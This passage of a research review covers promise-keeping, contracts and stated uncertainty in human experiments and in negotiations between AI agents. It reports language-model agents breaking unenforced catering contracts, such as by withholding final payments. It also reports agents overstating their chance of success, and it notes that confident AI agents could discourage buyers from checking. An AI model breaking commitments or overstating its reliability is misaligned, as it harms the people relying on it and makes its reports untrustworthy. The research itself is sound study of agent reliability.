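| Arrangement | Share of the best possible joint score | Games in which both finished | Promises to pay for a step that players broke |
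|---|---|---|---|
| Promises only | 77% | 60% | 32% |
| Points contract | 78% | 62% | 30% |
| Coded tile contract | 89% | 79% | 29% |
| Natural-language tile contract | 75% | 57% | 33% |

Only the coded tile contract clearly helped, because the agents made 38% fewer of these deals and relied on automatic transfers instead. They broke their remaining promises about as often as before.

The natural-language contract did the most harm on the boards where each player needed two chips from the other. Both players finished in 46% of those games, compared with 61% when they had only promises and 79% with the coded contract. The judge made only three errors in 1,155 approved moves, so its errors don't explain the gap. Both kinds of tile contract covered about 2.6 of the four squares the agents needed per game. Agents with the coded contract arranged more help during play, but a natural-language contract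 that covered only part of the route made agents too confident, and they often declined further help, usually on the grounds that they already had a contract.

Agents also did badly when only one of them needed help. With promises alone, no model found a deal on any of those 40 boards that left both players better off than playing alone. The coded contract raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's, and a player that gains nothing has little reason to sign. Points contracts could in principle reward the stronger player for helping, but in 39% of these games they gave points to only one side.

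On some boards, one player controls the last squares before the goal and no longer needs the other player once its own route is safe. These players broke 30% of their promises at those squares. The rate fell to 21% under a points contract, which could reward them if the other player finished.

### Whether contracts make probabilities unnecessary

A contract can solve the prisoner's dilemma without any stated probability. If a player who defects on a cooperator has to pay the other 2, defecting brings 1 instead of 3, and cooperating is better whatever the other does. Tewolde and colleagues compared such contracts with other arrangements, on a scale where 0 is the result if everyone defects and 100 if everyone cooperates. The models averaged 7 without any arrangement, 80 with contracts, and 70 with a mediator that could act for both players. They averaged 59 in repeated play with the same partner.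 When partners changed every round, the average was 32 if agents could see each other's past moves, and 23 if they could also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved.

In those games, software carried out every contract and every move worked as intended. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026) studies contracts without either guarantee. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash negotiated catering contracts in which prices could change, ingredients could spoil and nobody enforced the terms. The researchers treat a plan as compliant if it has at least a 95% probability of meeting the contract's terms, so their standard for keeping a contract is itself a probabilistic commitment.

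When the setting involved no randomness, the models agreed on fairly efficient contracts. In one highly unpredictable setting, only three of the nine model pairings reached contracts that benefited both sides on average. Across all settings, 23% of contracts fell short of the 95% standard even if both sides did their best to comply. None specified what should happen if the supplier fell short, unless the researchers prompted the models to include such clauses. An agent that promises 100 meals a week needs to know how likely it is to have the ingredients, and writing the promise into a contract does not provide that information.

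Sajja and colleagues then had the models carry out a separate set of contracts. Told only to maximise their own gains, the models broke the terms in 16% to 90% of games against a partner that kept its side. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a customer, did so most often, typically by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so bad luck does not explain the breaches. The rate fell to between 3% and 13% when the models were told either not to break a contract first or that they would deal with the partner again, but they usually earned less. An enforceable final payment would address the withholding directly, without requiring a percentage from the customer.

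Enforcement helps less in the joint project, where the members already want to succeed. If six members each deliver with probability 0.9, independently, they all deliver 53% of the time and earn an average total of 32. Working alone, they would earn a total of 36. A contract that makes members compensate each other only redistributes that 32, unless it also makes them more reliable. If the six always succeed or fail together, they average 54 and should go ahead, but the compensation clause is worthless to them because whenever one member owes the others for failing, every other member owes the same.

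## Experiments on how promises change cooperation

Many people keep promises that nobody enforces, even when breaking the promise would earn them more money and the other person is a stranger they will never meet again. A supplier that gave percentages instead of promises might lose this effect, so it matters how large the effect is and what causes it.

### A promise with known odds

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, had students in California play a game once, for money, with an anonymous partner. An investor could stay out, which gave both players $5. If the investor went in, the partner could either take $14 and leave the investor nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that paid the investor $12 on five of its six numbers and nothing on the sixth. Investors never learned what their partners had chosen, so those who got nothing couldn't tell whether the partner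 had taken the $14 or rolled the losing number.

In some sessions, partners could first write the investor a non-binding message. The researchers also ran a version in which staying out paid each player $7, to make going in less attractive.

| Payoff for staying out | Messages from partner | Investors who went in | Partners who chose to roll | Pairs in which both did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | No | 56% | 44% | 20% |
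| $5 | Yes | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| $7 | No | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| $7 | Yes | 47% | 49% | 31% |

Across the two versions, 79% of partners who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who wrote something else or nothing. Part of this gap probably arises because people who already mean to roll are more willing to promise it. Even so, the promises were useful to investors. When staying out paid $7, going in was worth about $8.30 on average after a promise and $1.60 without one. But an investor who got nothing after a promise could be only about 61% sure that the partner had broken it.

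*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind repeat of the experiment, designed to rule out the possibility that people kept promises to impress an outside observer. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

These partners promised to roll the die but did not promise that the investor would get $12, and both sides knew the odds. A supplier would make the same kind of commitment by saying, "We will keep the truck on your job, and if we do, there is an 83% chance that the parts will arrive." The experiment shows that a promise about conduct can work even when everyone knows the result is uncertain.

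### Guilt or keeping one's word

Charness and Dufwenberg explain their results by guilt aversion, the idea that people feel bad when they give others less than those others expected. Suppose the partner thinks that the investor puts a probability τ on a roll. A roll is worth $10 to the investor on average, so by not rolling, the partner disappoints an expectation of 10τ dollars. If γ measures how much each dollar of disappointment bothers the partner, the partner rolls when

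14 − 10γτ < 10, or γτ > 0.4.

On this account, a promise works by raising τ. When τ is 0.8, everyone with a γ above 0.5 rolls. If a hedged message lowers τ to 0.5, only people with a γ above 0.8 roll.

The researchers asked partners to guess what investors expected. In the $5 version with messages from partners, those who rolled guessed 73% on average, and those who didn't roll guessed 45%. This gap fits guilt aversion, but it would also arise if people assumed that others could predict what they would do.

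Vanberg (2008) separated the two in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* Pairs of students in Germany exchanged messages, and then a computer picked one of each pair to choose between the same two options, with payoffs in euros. In half the pairs, the computer replaced the other person with someone from a different pair before the choice was made. The chooser knew about the switch and could read what the new person had been promised, but the new person knew nothing of the switch. A chooser could therefore face someone who expected a roll because of another person's promise. The table covers choosers who had themselves promised to roll.

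| Who the chooser faced | Chooser's guess of the other person's confidence in a roll (0 to 1) | Choosers who rolled |
|---|---|---|
| The person they had promised | 0.80 | 73% |
| Someone with a promise from another chooser | 0.76 | 54% |
| Someone with no promise | 0.62 | 52% |

When the other person had received a promise from someone else, choosers thought that person expected more, but they acted almost the same. Having made the promise themselves made a difference of about 19 points, even though they thought the other person's expectations were nearly the same. Vanberg concludes that people care about keeping their word for its own sake.

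Other people seem to anticipate this. Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, told participants that the chance of a switch was either 25% or 75%. Recipients of a promise rated their confidence in a roll at 0.74 on the same 0-to-1 scale when a switch was unlikely and 0.55 when it was likely. Without a promise, the chance of a switch made almost no difference to confidence.

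Vanberg's result leaves open whether people care about expectations they have raised themselves. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, tested this with 280 students in Los Angeles. One player sent a message, and the other decided whether to stay in the game. A random device then determined whether the first player could pay the second anything. A reliable device allowed payment five times in six, and an unreliable one allowed it one time in six. Both players learned which device they had. The first player decided how much to give, up to $12, if payment turned out to be possible.

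Players who had promised to pay gave an average of $7.08 with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one. Among players who hadn't promised, the device made no significant difference. Ederer and Stremitzer conclude that people try to meet expectations, but mainly those that their own promises support.

Promisors gave only 8% less with the unreliable device, even though someone who believed a promise of the full $12 could expect just $2 on average with it, compared with $10 with the reliable one. A supplier that says "80%" instead of promising outright lowers expectations by much less. If the reduction in giving is proportional to the drop in expectations, lowering the expected payment from $12 to $9.60 would cost the recipient about 18 cents. This estimate is rough, partly because anonymous strangers may care less about disappointing each other than long-standing business partners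 do.

The players in this experiment had also already promised when the device lowered expectations. A supplier that states a percentage instead of promising gives up the motive Vanberg found, and that looks like the larger loss.

### Relying more to make a promise stick

If people dislike letting others down, a recipient may be able to make a promisor more likely to keep a promise by having more to lose if it is broken. Stone and Stremitzer (2020), in *Promises, Reliance, and Psychological Lock-In*, call this psychological lock-in. In their game, two players could promise to cooperate before learning which of them would be the promisor. The recipient then invested between 0 and 6, and cooperating cost the promisor $3 regardless of the investment.

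A recipient who invested nothing got $12 if the promisor cooperated and $6 otherwise. Investing 1 changed these amounts to $12.25 and $5, and investing 6 changed them to $11 and $0. Investing more than 1 therefore lowered the recipient's payoff whether or not the promisor cooperated, and made sense only as a way to pressure the promisor.

With no enforcement, 23% of recipients invested more than 1, compared with 14% in a version where promises weren't possible. The pressure of a larger investment raised promisors' willingness to cooperate from 39% at an investment of 1 to 49% at an investment of 6, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. But at the cooperation rates in the experiment, recipients would have earned an average of $5.39 by investing 6 and $8.46 by investing nothing.

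In another version, a promisor who broke a promise had to pay expectation damages, as long as the recipient had invested at least 1.

| | No enforcement | Expectation damages |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients who invested too little (0) | 56% | 33% |
| Recipients who invested the best amount (1) | 22% | 59% |
| Recipients who invested too much (2 or more) | 23% | 8% |
| Players who made a promise | 82% | 64% |
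| Promisors who kept it | 48% | 93% |

Economists usually worry that damages encourage excessive reliance, but here they reduced it, because recipients no longer needed to put pressure on promisors. (Cooperation was always worth more in total than it cost, so the usual problem of relying on a delivery that may not be worth making could not arise.)

Enforcement had a drawback when the recipient invested nothing. In that case, promisors could break their promise without paying damages in either version, yet only 25% were willing to keep it in the version with damages, compared with 47% in the version without them. Promisors may have felt released when the recipient passed up the protection on offer. Similarly, *To support trust and trustworthiness* (2024) reports that communicating roughly doubled people's ability to elicit trustworthy behaviour, but choosing to punish as well cancelled out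 the gain.

A buyer may be able to apply this kind of pressure, and make a promise slightly safer, just by telling the supplier about the backup it is turning down. In *Promise keeping and reliance damage*, Sengupta and Vanberg (2022) had investors give up an alternative that turned out to be worth either €3 or €7. Their partners learned its value before deciding whether to share the proceeds fairly. When investors would later find out what they had missed, partners kept 60% of their promises if the alternative was worth €7 and 44% if it was worth €3. When investors would never find out, the rates were 71% and 76%, which did not differ significantly. The researchers ran these two sets of sessions five months apart, so comparisons within each set are more informative than comparisons between them. Sengupta and Vanberg think people want to avoid causing regret.

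### Promises that leave room for excuses

A promise to try gives the promisor an excuse, as D'Cruz and Kalef warned. Grubiak (2025), in *Promises, image concerns, and excuses*, tested how people use such an excuse. Paired players could promise each other "to do my best" to bring about an equal split of £6 each. The alternative gave the promisor £10 and the other person nothing. To choose between the two splits, players first had to count the ones in 15 grids of digits. If the computer stopped them before they finished, it picked a split at random.

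In one version, everyone had five minutes, far longer than they needed, so a selfish result was clearly the player's own choice. In the other, the computer could cut players off at any moment, so a player who chose the selfish split could let the other person blame the computer. Most people kept their promises in the first version, but a significant number broke them in the second. Cooperation was still higher than when people couldn't promise, and Grubiak found no sign that people who had promised worked slowly in the hope of being cut off.

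Saying "80%" gives the supplier the same kind of excuse, because the buyer can't tell whether a delivery failed because of a storm or because the supplier lent the truck to someone else. Grubiak's results suggest that some suppliers would use this excuse, though many would not. Letting the buyer see the truck's schedule would remove the excuse.

A promise can also be incomplete because it doesn't mention something that might happen. In *Incomplete Promises and the Norm of Keeping Promises*, Mittlaender Leme de Souza (2024) found that people who made incomplete promises distorted their beliefs in ways that let them break those promises without feeling guilty. Even neutral observers considered breaking them more acceptable. A supplier that makes a conditional promise, specifying what it will do if the road closes, has less room for such excuses than one that promises only "we will deliver by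 Friday".

Making a commitment seems to matter more than its exact wording. *Promises on the go* (2023) describes two experiments with 406 students at a German cafeteria. In the first, 63% of those who promised to return at least half of a €4 payment did so, while 22% of a group that chose whether to return money gave any back. In the second, 54% kept a promise to stamp and post a card within a week. When the researchers left the word "promise" out of the commitment, 52% posted the card.

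Ready-made promises may do little, however. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) replaced free messages with a single ready-made promise that players could choose whether to send, and people behaved much as they did with no messages. Grubiak's ready-made promises worked better, perhaps because both players exchanged them. But exchanging promises is not reliably better than making them one way. Ederer and Stremitzer found that when people could promise each other, they made more promises over time but did not keep more of them.

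Promises in these experiments may partly reveal who is already trustworthy instead of making people more trustworthy. *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* reports that people who promised were more trustworthy even when nobody received their message. But when the researchers allowed people to communicate without promising, average cooperation did not fall. If this interpretation is right, a supplier that stopped promising would behave much as before, but its buyers would lose a useful signal of its trustworthiness.

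### What a percentage might lose

None of these experiments compared an outright promise with a stated percentage, but the explanations suggest that adding a probability to a promise would have a very different effect from replacing the promise with a probability.

| Reason for keeping a promise | "We will keep the truck on your job, and delivery is then 80% likely" | "Delivery is 80% likely" |
|---|---|---|
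| Keeping one's word | Applies in full to the truck | Does not apply, because the supplier has promised nothing |
| Meeting expectations | Slightly weaker than after an outright promise of delivery | Probably very weak, since expectations mattered mainly after a promise |
| Avoiding regret | Applies if the buyer gave up something valuable and will know it | Perhaps weaker, since the buyer accepted the odds |
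| Looking trustworthy | Applies if the buyer can check what happened to the truck | Weak, because any failure could be one of the expected 20% |

A commitment to an 80% chance of delivery falls between the two columns. The supplier has given its word, but people may care less about keeping a probability above a threshold than about keeping a truck on a job.

### When the promisor is an AI agent

All the promisors in these experiments were people. An AI agent may feel no guilt, so a buyer that overspends to put pressure on it could be wasting money. Stone and Stremitzer note that companies may not feel guilt either, but argue that employees may feel bound by promises they make on a company's behalf, even though the company bears the cost of keeping them. A company that lets software negotiate for it loses that source of reliability.

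The people who carry out an AI agent's promises may not feel bound by them. A driver who learns that an agent has promised a Friday delivery is in much the same position as the choosers in Vanberg's experiment who were switched to a partner relying on someone else's promise. Those choosers were hardly more likely to honour the promise than if none had been made. Employees who see the promise as their company's own might take it more seriously, but the company would be wise to give them other reasons to keep it.

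Stone and Stremitzer's other reply applies better to AI agents. In a follow-up survey, they found that observers were more willing to punish someone for breaking a promise when the recipient had relied on it heavily. A company that cares about its reputation therefore has a reason to keep its agent's promises, whether or not the agent cares about them.

Language models sometimes keep promises that nobody enforces, but how often depends heavily on their instructions. In the catering experiment by Sajja and colleagues, for example, models broke far fewer contracts when the researchers told them not to be the first to break one. People are motivated to keep a promise partly because they gave their word, but the company may have to instruct an AI agent to keep its promises, or block it from reassigning the truck.

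## Experiments on how stated doubt changes trust

A supplier whose agent gives an 80% chance of delivery may lose the order to a rival whose agent promises delivery outright. If buyers penalize honest doubt, suppliers have good reason to hide it. Psychologists have studied how people respond to stated doubt, mostly in experiments on advice. A hedge can change how much people trust a speaker, both before they know the result and after a failure, and how well they decide. These effects don't always go together. A buyer that would otherwise have prepared at odds of 0.6 gains from hearing about the risk, even if it then trusts the supplier less.

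### Uncertain advice and unconfident advisers

Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons asked whether people dislike uncertain advice or only advisers who seem unsure of themselves. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In several of them, people predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games, using advice based on betting markets. Some advisers made a flat prediction, such as "The Chicago Cubs will win the game", while others gave odds or a range of scores. The researchers also had some advisers begin with "I am not sure, but".

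That opening clearly lowered people's ratings of the advice, but stating the odds did not. According to *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), an economics blog post that quotes the results at length, people rated "a 57% chance" above a flat prediction, and "I am X% confident" about the same as one. More than four in five people chose an adviser who gave approximate odds over one who made flat predictions.

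These results are encouraging for an honest supplier, but they mostly concern trust before people know the outcome. They also provide little evidence of whether people use the stated probability well. Someone picking a winner should choose the Cubs whether their chance is 57% or 95%, but a buyer with a threshold of 0.7 should prepare for delivery at 95% and take its backup at 57%.

Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, tested how stating uncertainty affects whether people follow advice. In 12 studies with 17,615 participants, people made a forecast, then saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human adviser. Some also saw a range, such as a 75% chance that two football teams would score between 30 and 60 points in total. Participants earned more for accurate forecasts. Adding a range made them about 3 percentage points more likely to choose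 the adviser's forecast over their own. This small effect was in the same direction in nine of the ten studies on sport, but statistically significant in only five.

The advice was usually better than people's own guesses, so following it more often usually helped them. But the effect of the range did not depend on how good the advice was, and some participants received random advice. The range seems to have made the adviser more persuasive without helping people tell good advice from bad. A supplier that invents its "80%" might therefore at first gain as much trust from the number as one that calculates it from delivery records.

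### Percentages and words

Participants in the 2018 studies did object to advice that a team "will probably win", rating it below an unqualified prediction. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) reports that they had no such objection to "more likely to win", so the use of words instead of numbers cannot alone explain the lower rating. Perhaps they heard "probably" as hesitation by the adviser and "more likely" as a fact about the teams.

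Words also convey less than numbers. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) note in *When Should I Trust This?* that people differ widely in how they interpret phrases such as "very confident". Suppose a supplier tells two buyers that the parts will "probably" arrive, and one takes this to mean 60% and the other 80%. If both need at least a 70% chance to rely on the delivery, the first will use its backup and the second will prepare for the parts to arrive. A buyer's AI agent may add to the confusion, because *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports that language models assign different probabilities to such words than people do.

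*Combining probability forecasts* (2019) reports that when people hear forecasts from more than one source, they tend to average numerical ones but treat each verbal one as additional evidence. If a supplier and a carrier both told a buyer that delivery had a 60% chance, the buyer would stay near 60%. If both said "likely", the buyer might conclude that delivery was very likely, even if the supplier was only repeating what the carrier had said.

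Percentages can be ambiguous. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight American chatbot users about what it means for an AI system to be, say, 85% confident. Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview. A buyer that orders 100 parts could similarly read "80%" as a forecast that 80 of them will arrive by Friday. The wording "In eight out of ten weeks like this one, the whole order arrives by Friday" is harder to misread.

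### After a confident speaker is wrong

Speakers who sound certain can lose more credibility than those who sound unsure when listeners learn they were wrong. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues tested this in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), which Jarrett describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007). In one experiment, 48 students read versions of a trial transcript in which a witness was either certain or unsure. Students who saw no error found the certain witness more credible. When the witness was wrong about the time of a theft by an hour and a half, students found the unsure witness more credible. A second experiment with 103 people, on two witnesses to a car accident, found the same reversal.

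*The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, 2008) concludes that a source's credibility depends on whether its belief was justified. Suppose a supplier promises a 95% chance of on-time delivery, and a freak storm then delays the shipment. The supplier may keep more of the buyer's trust if it had checked the road before giving that figure than if it had guessed, provided the buyer can find out which it did.

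In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) separately measured what people thought of an adviser and how far they followed the advice. Participants estimated strangers' weights from photographs. Each had an adviser who was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and either right or wrong five times in a row.

In the first study, 184 people saw the results as they went along. Of the two advisers who were always wrong, they rated the confident one less credible, at an average of 2.23 compared with 2.84 for the unconfident one. Among advisers who were right, the confident one was rated slightly higher, at 4.00 compared with 3.67. But only the adviser's accuracy significantly affected how far people moved their estimates towards the advice.

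The second study, with 377 people, varied how easily participants could check the results. Those who never saw the results moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way towards an unconfident one's, whether or not the adviser was right. Others could give up a lottery ticket to learn how accurate the adviser had been, and 35% of those with a confident adviser ever did so, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. Confidence therefore persuaded people and made them less likely to check. An AI agent that meets each buyer only once could exploit both effects.

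Real buyers will rarely see overconfidence this blatant. An adviser whose "95%" predictions were well calibrated would get five in a row wrong about once in every three million runs of five.

Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, found that people can also escape blame by expressing confidence only through posture and tone of voice. They had 444 people choose a partner for a paid test of reading emotions in faces. One candidate was confident about a practice round and the other was cautious. Some participants read the candidates' written statements. Others watched videos in which the candidates gave only background information about themselves, one lounging and speaking firmly, the other hunching and speaking softly. Participants then learned that both candidates had scored below average. The table shows how desirable they rated each candidate as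 a partner, from 1 to 6.

| | Before the scores | After the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Written statements: confident candidate | 4.39 | 2.80 |
| Written statements: cautious candidate | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| Written statements: share choosing the confident one | 68% | 40% |
| Body language: confident candidate | 4.12 | 2.82 |
| Body language: cautious candidate | 3.07 | 2.45 |
| Body language: share choosing the confident one | 69% | 67% |

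The candidate who had written "I probably scored below average" lost nothing when this turned out to be true. Two repeats found a similar pattern, one with 311 people and female candidates, the other with 201 people and a different task. Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to plausible deniability, since it is hard to hold someone accountable for their posture. In a later experiment, confident body language did backfire when it was clearly tied to a claim that could be proved false.

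When an AI agent negotiates in writing, a breezy "You're in good hands" might have an effect similar to that of posture. The phrase sounds like a promise but commits the supplier to nothing that a buyer could later check. A stated probability of 80% can at least be tested against a long record of outcomes.

### When the speaker is an AI system

In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested how people respond when a language model's answers begin with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". The phrases made people less confident in the answers and less likely to accept them. More recent experiments have looked more closely at whether the answers people reject are wrong.

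In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 210 people review recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI model which puzzle pieces to place. The model was GPT-4.1, which is now old, and it chose the right piece only 36% of the time in the puzzles the researchers used. Participants judged whether each move was right and said whether they would accept it. The researchers varied the model's messages and whether participants could see the board. The last column, calculated from the acceptance rates, shows the share of good decisions, in which participants accepted a correct move or did not accept a wrong one.

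| What people saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves | Good decisions if 36% of moves are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% | 42% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| The same, with doubt added to wrong moves only | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| The same, with doubt added where the model was unsure | 60% | 50% | 54% |
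| The original message and the board | 65% | 30% | 68% |

Expressing doubt about the wrong moves helped people nearly as much as showing them the board. But the researchers did this by looking up which moves were wrong, which a working system can't do. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, 13 of the 42 moves they marked as doubtful were correct. People's decisions were no better than with the description alone. They accepted fewer moves, both correct and wrong, though these differences were not statistically significant.

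The same thing could happen to a buyer. The supplier whose chance of delivery is 0.9 in half the weeks and 0.6 in the other half might have an agent that attaches a warning to half its messages. If the buyer takes its backup whenever it sees a warning and otherwise prepares, it averages 40 when every warning falls in a 0.6 week and 32.5 when the warnings fall at random. It would average 35 by ignoring them all, so the warnings help only if more than two-thirds of them fall in 0.6 weeks.

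The precise description cut acceptance of wrong moves from 78% to 57% without expressing any doubt. It told people which piece the model had placed, so they could notice a mistake themselves. A supplier's agent could similarly state which parts are on the truck and when it leaves. The buyer might then spot a wrong part number, which a probability would not have revealed.

Other experiments suggest that stated uncertainty can change behaviour without helping people find errors. Warren and colleagues describe earlier research in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that compared several formats for showing uncertainty. Marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often. Showing uncertainty about the relations within an answer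 made people click fewer links and search the web less. They seem to have relied on the uncertainty the AI displayed instead of checking for themselves.

Poelitz and colleagues describe another study in which people followed an AI's high-confidence recommendations more than its low-confidence ones, but didn't make better decisions. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for the people. Our buyer doesn't have this problem, because its backup is worth 30 however uncertain the delivery is. A stated probability is most useful to someone whose alternative doesn't fail in the same cases.

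In the largest of these experiments, by Warren and colleagues, even a big difference in stated confidence had little effect on how accurate people thought an answer was. They showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers gave a confidence of 85% or 30%, while others used a label or phrase to express high or low confidence. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. If people had taken 85% and 30% literally, the gap should have been much larger. People also trusted percentages slightly less than plain high or low labels.

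After people learned whether the answer was correct, the kind of indicator no longer made a significant difference to their trust, while correctness had a very large effect. This comparison pooled high- and low-confidence answers, so it does not show whether people forgive an error more easily when the chatbot gave the answer a low confidence figure. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed expected to be more forgiving in that case. They said they would lose trust in a chatbot that was confident and wrong, and one added, "I would probably not use AI again."

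### From advice to commitments

Unlike someone forecasting a baseball game, a supplier can affect the outcome, so a buyer that hears "80%" may suspect that the supplier won't try hard or is preparing an excuse. A rival that promises delivery outright gives the buyer less reason to suspect this, even if it delivers no more often.

The partner experiment by Tenney and colleagues is closer to the supplier's situation, because the candidates were talking about their own performance. Most people at first preferred the confident candidate. But the cautious one expected to have done badly, whereas a supplier that says "80%" still expects to deliver. The candidates had also already taken the test, so nobody could suspect them of planning to try less hard.

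In Gaertig and Simmons's experiments, people penalized speakers for doubt that seemed to be their own ("I am not sure") but accepted doubt about the game ("a 57% chance"). If this carries over to commitments, a supplier would keep more trust by saying "The road is open in 80% of weeks" than by saying "We're 80% sure we'll deliver". But a supplier could also use the same impersonal wording to disguise its own choices.

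Explaining the doubt may not reassure the buyer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which 208 people made decisions with advice from an AI system. They were more confident in their decisions when the system was more certain (about 5.9 versus 5.6 on a seven-point scale). Explaining the system's uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the system. But these people were judging advice, and a buyer may care more about reasons when the supplier could have removed the cause of the doubt.

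In the repeated games run by Fudenberg and colleagues, players were patient when a bad move might have been an accident, but they knew the true error rate, which a buyer usually doesn't. Grubiak's experiment measured how people who had made a promise behaved when they had an excuse for breaking it. It did not measure how listeners reacted to hearing an excuse beforehand.

None of these experiments tested whether trust in a hedged promise depends on whether the doubt comes from chance or from the speaker's own will. The evidence on hedged commitments is therefore limited and mostly indirect, and there is even less on those made by AI agents.

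Researchers could test the question directly by adapting the die-rolling game of Charness and Dufwenberg. One group of partners would write "I will roll", another "There is an 80% chance that I will roll", and a third "I will roll, and a roll pays you five times in six". They could then compare how many investors choose to invest and how many partners roll. They could also ask investors who got nothing whether they would trust the same partner again. The game could be repeated with AI agents as the partners.

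## How well AI agents predict and keep their commitments

An AI agent can fail to keep a commitment in three ways. It can overestimate its chance of success, so that it tries and fails more often than it said it would. It can promise something it has no means of doing, or it can have the means and not use them.

An agent's commitments can fail in different ways, and each takes different evidence to detect. If an agent misjudges its chances of success, the error shows up only in a record of many attempts. Anyone who knows an agent's tools and when it runs can spot an impossible promise as soon as the agent makes it. Detecting that an agent broke a promise it could have kept requires comparing what it said with a log of what it did.

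### Misjudging the chance of success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents can predict their own success. Agents running on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 programming tasks. The average task needed changes to about 107 lines of code in four files. Other copies of the same model then estimated the chance of success.

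Some copies saw only the task and the existing code. Others saw the work when it was a quarter, half or three-quarters done. After the work was finished, one copy judged whether the solution was correct, and another was told to look for bugs before judging. The table shows their average estimates.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
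| Before starting | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter done | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Half done | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters done | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Finished | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Finished, after hunting for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Nearly all the averages are too high. A buyer that heard "77%" from a supplier with a true rate of 22% would prepare and lose 18 on average, when its backup would have brought 30. But six orders are enough to detect an error this large by the statistical standard used earlier.

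The agents' estimates fell as the work went on, but they fell by about as much on attempts that later succeeded as on those that failed. A buyer who treated the falling estimates as warnings would have learned very little from them.

Reviewers that looked for bugs gave the best-calibrated estimates, though these were still 20 to 40 percentage points too high on average. In one case, an agent made a small fix to a library website's search. The ordinary reviewer gave the fix an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later step would still leave out the missing information and gave the fix a 25% chance, and it did fail. Looking for bugs raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

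A useful estimate should also be higher for tasks that succeed than for tasks that fail. If we pick one success and one failure at random, an agent that guesses will rate the success higher half the time. The ordinary reviewers did so 51% to 58% of the time. The agents that had seen only the task did slightly better, at 53% to 64%, perhaps because plausible-looking solutions reassure the reviewers. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance.

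For GPT-5.2-Codex, rescaling the ordinary reviewer's estimates with a simple formula fitted to the actual results left an average gap of 1 percentage point between stated and actual success, compared with 30 points for bug hunting. But rescaling adds no information about individual tasks. The original estimates barely separated successes from failures, so the rescaled ones are probably close to 35% for most tasks. An agent that quoted them would do little to show which tasks were likely to succeed, much like the supplier that says "75%" every week.

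### Newer models and other tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) also found that all the models tested were overconfident, although most could tell better than chance which tasks they would complete. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, except among Claude models. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its success rate on all five sets of agent tasks with each of three methods.

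More capable models seem to overestimate their chances of success less. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate, before starting, their chance of completing command-line jobs such as configuring a server. One of them, GLM-5.2, is among the strongest models with openly available weights, while the other two are small enough to run on a personal device.

| | Success on easier set | Overestimate | Success on harder set | Overestimate |
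|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

On one of the harder tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in none. Because the predictions were the same, a buyer would need the models' track records to know which one to rely on.

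The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic may do better still, but they are poor at forecasting how long their work will take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed them on the same tasks in separate runs. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.6 for Claude Fable 5.1, 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents mostly overestimated, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their own work will take. All three agents gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, but Sol's median run took 6 minutes.

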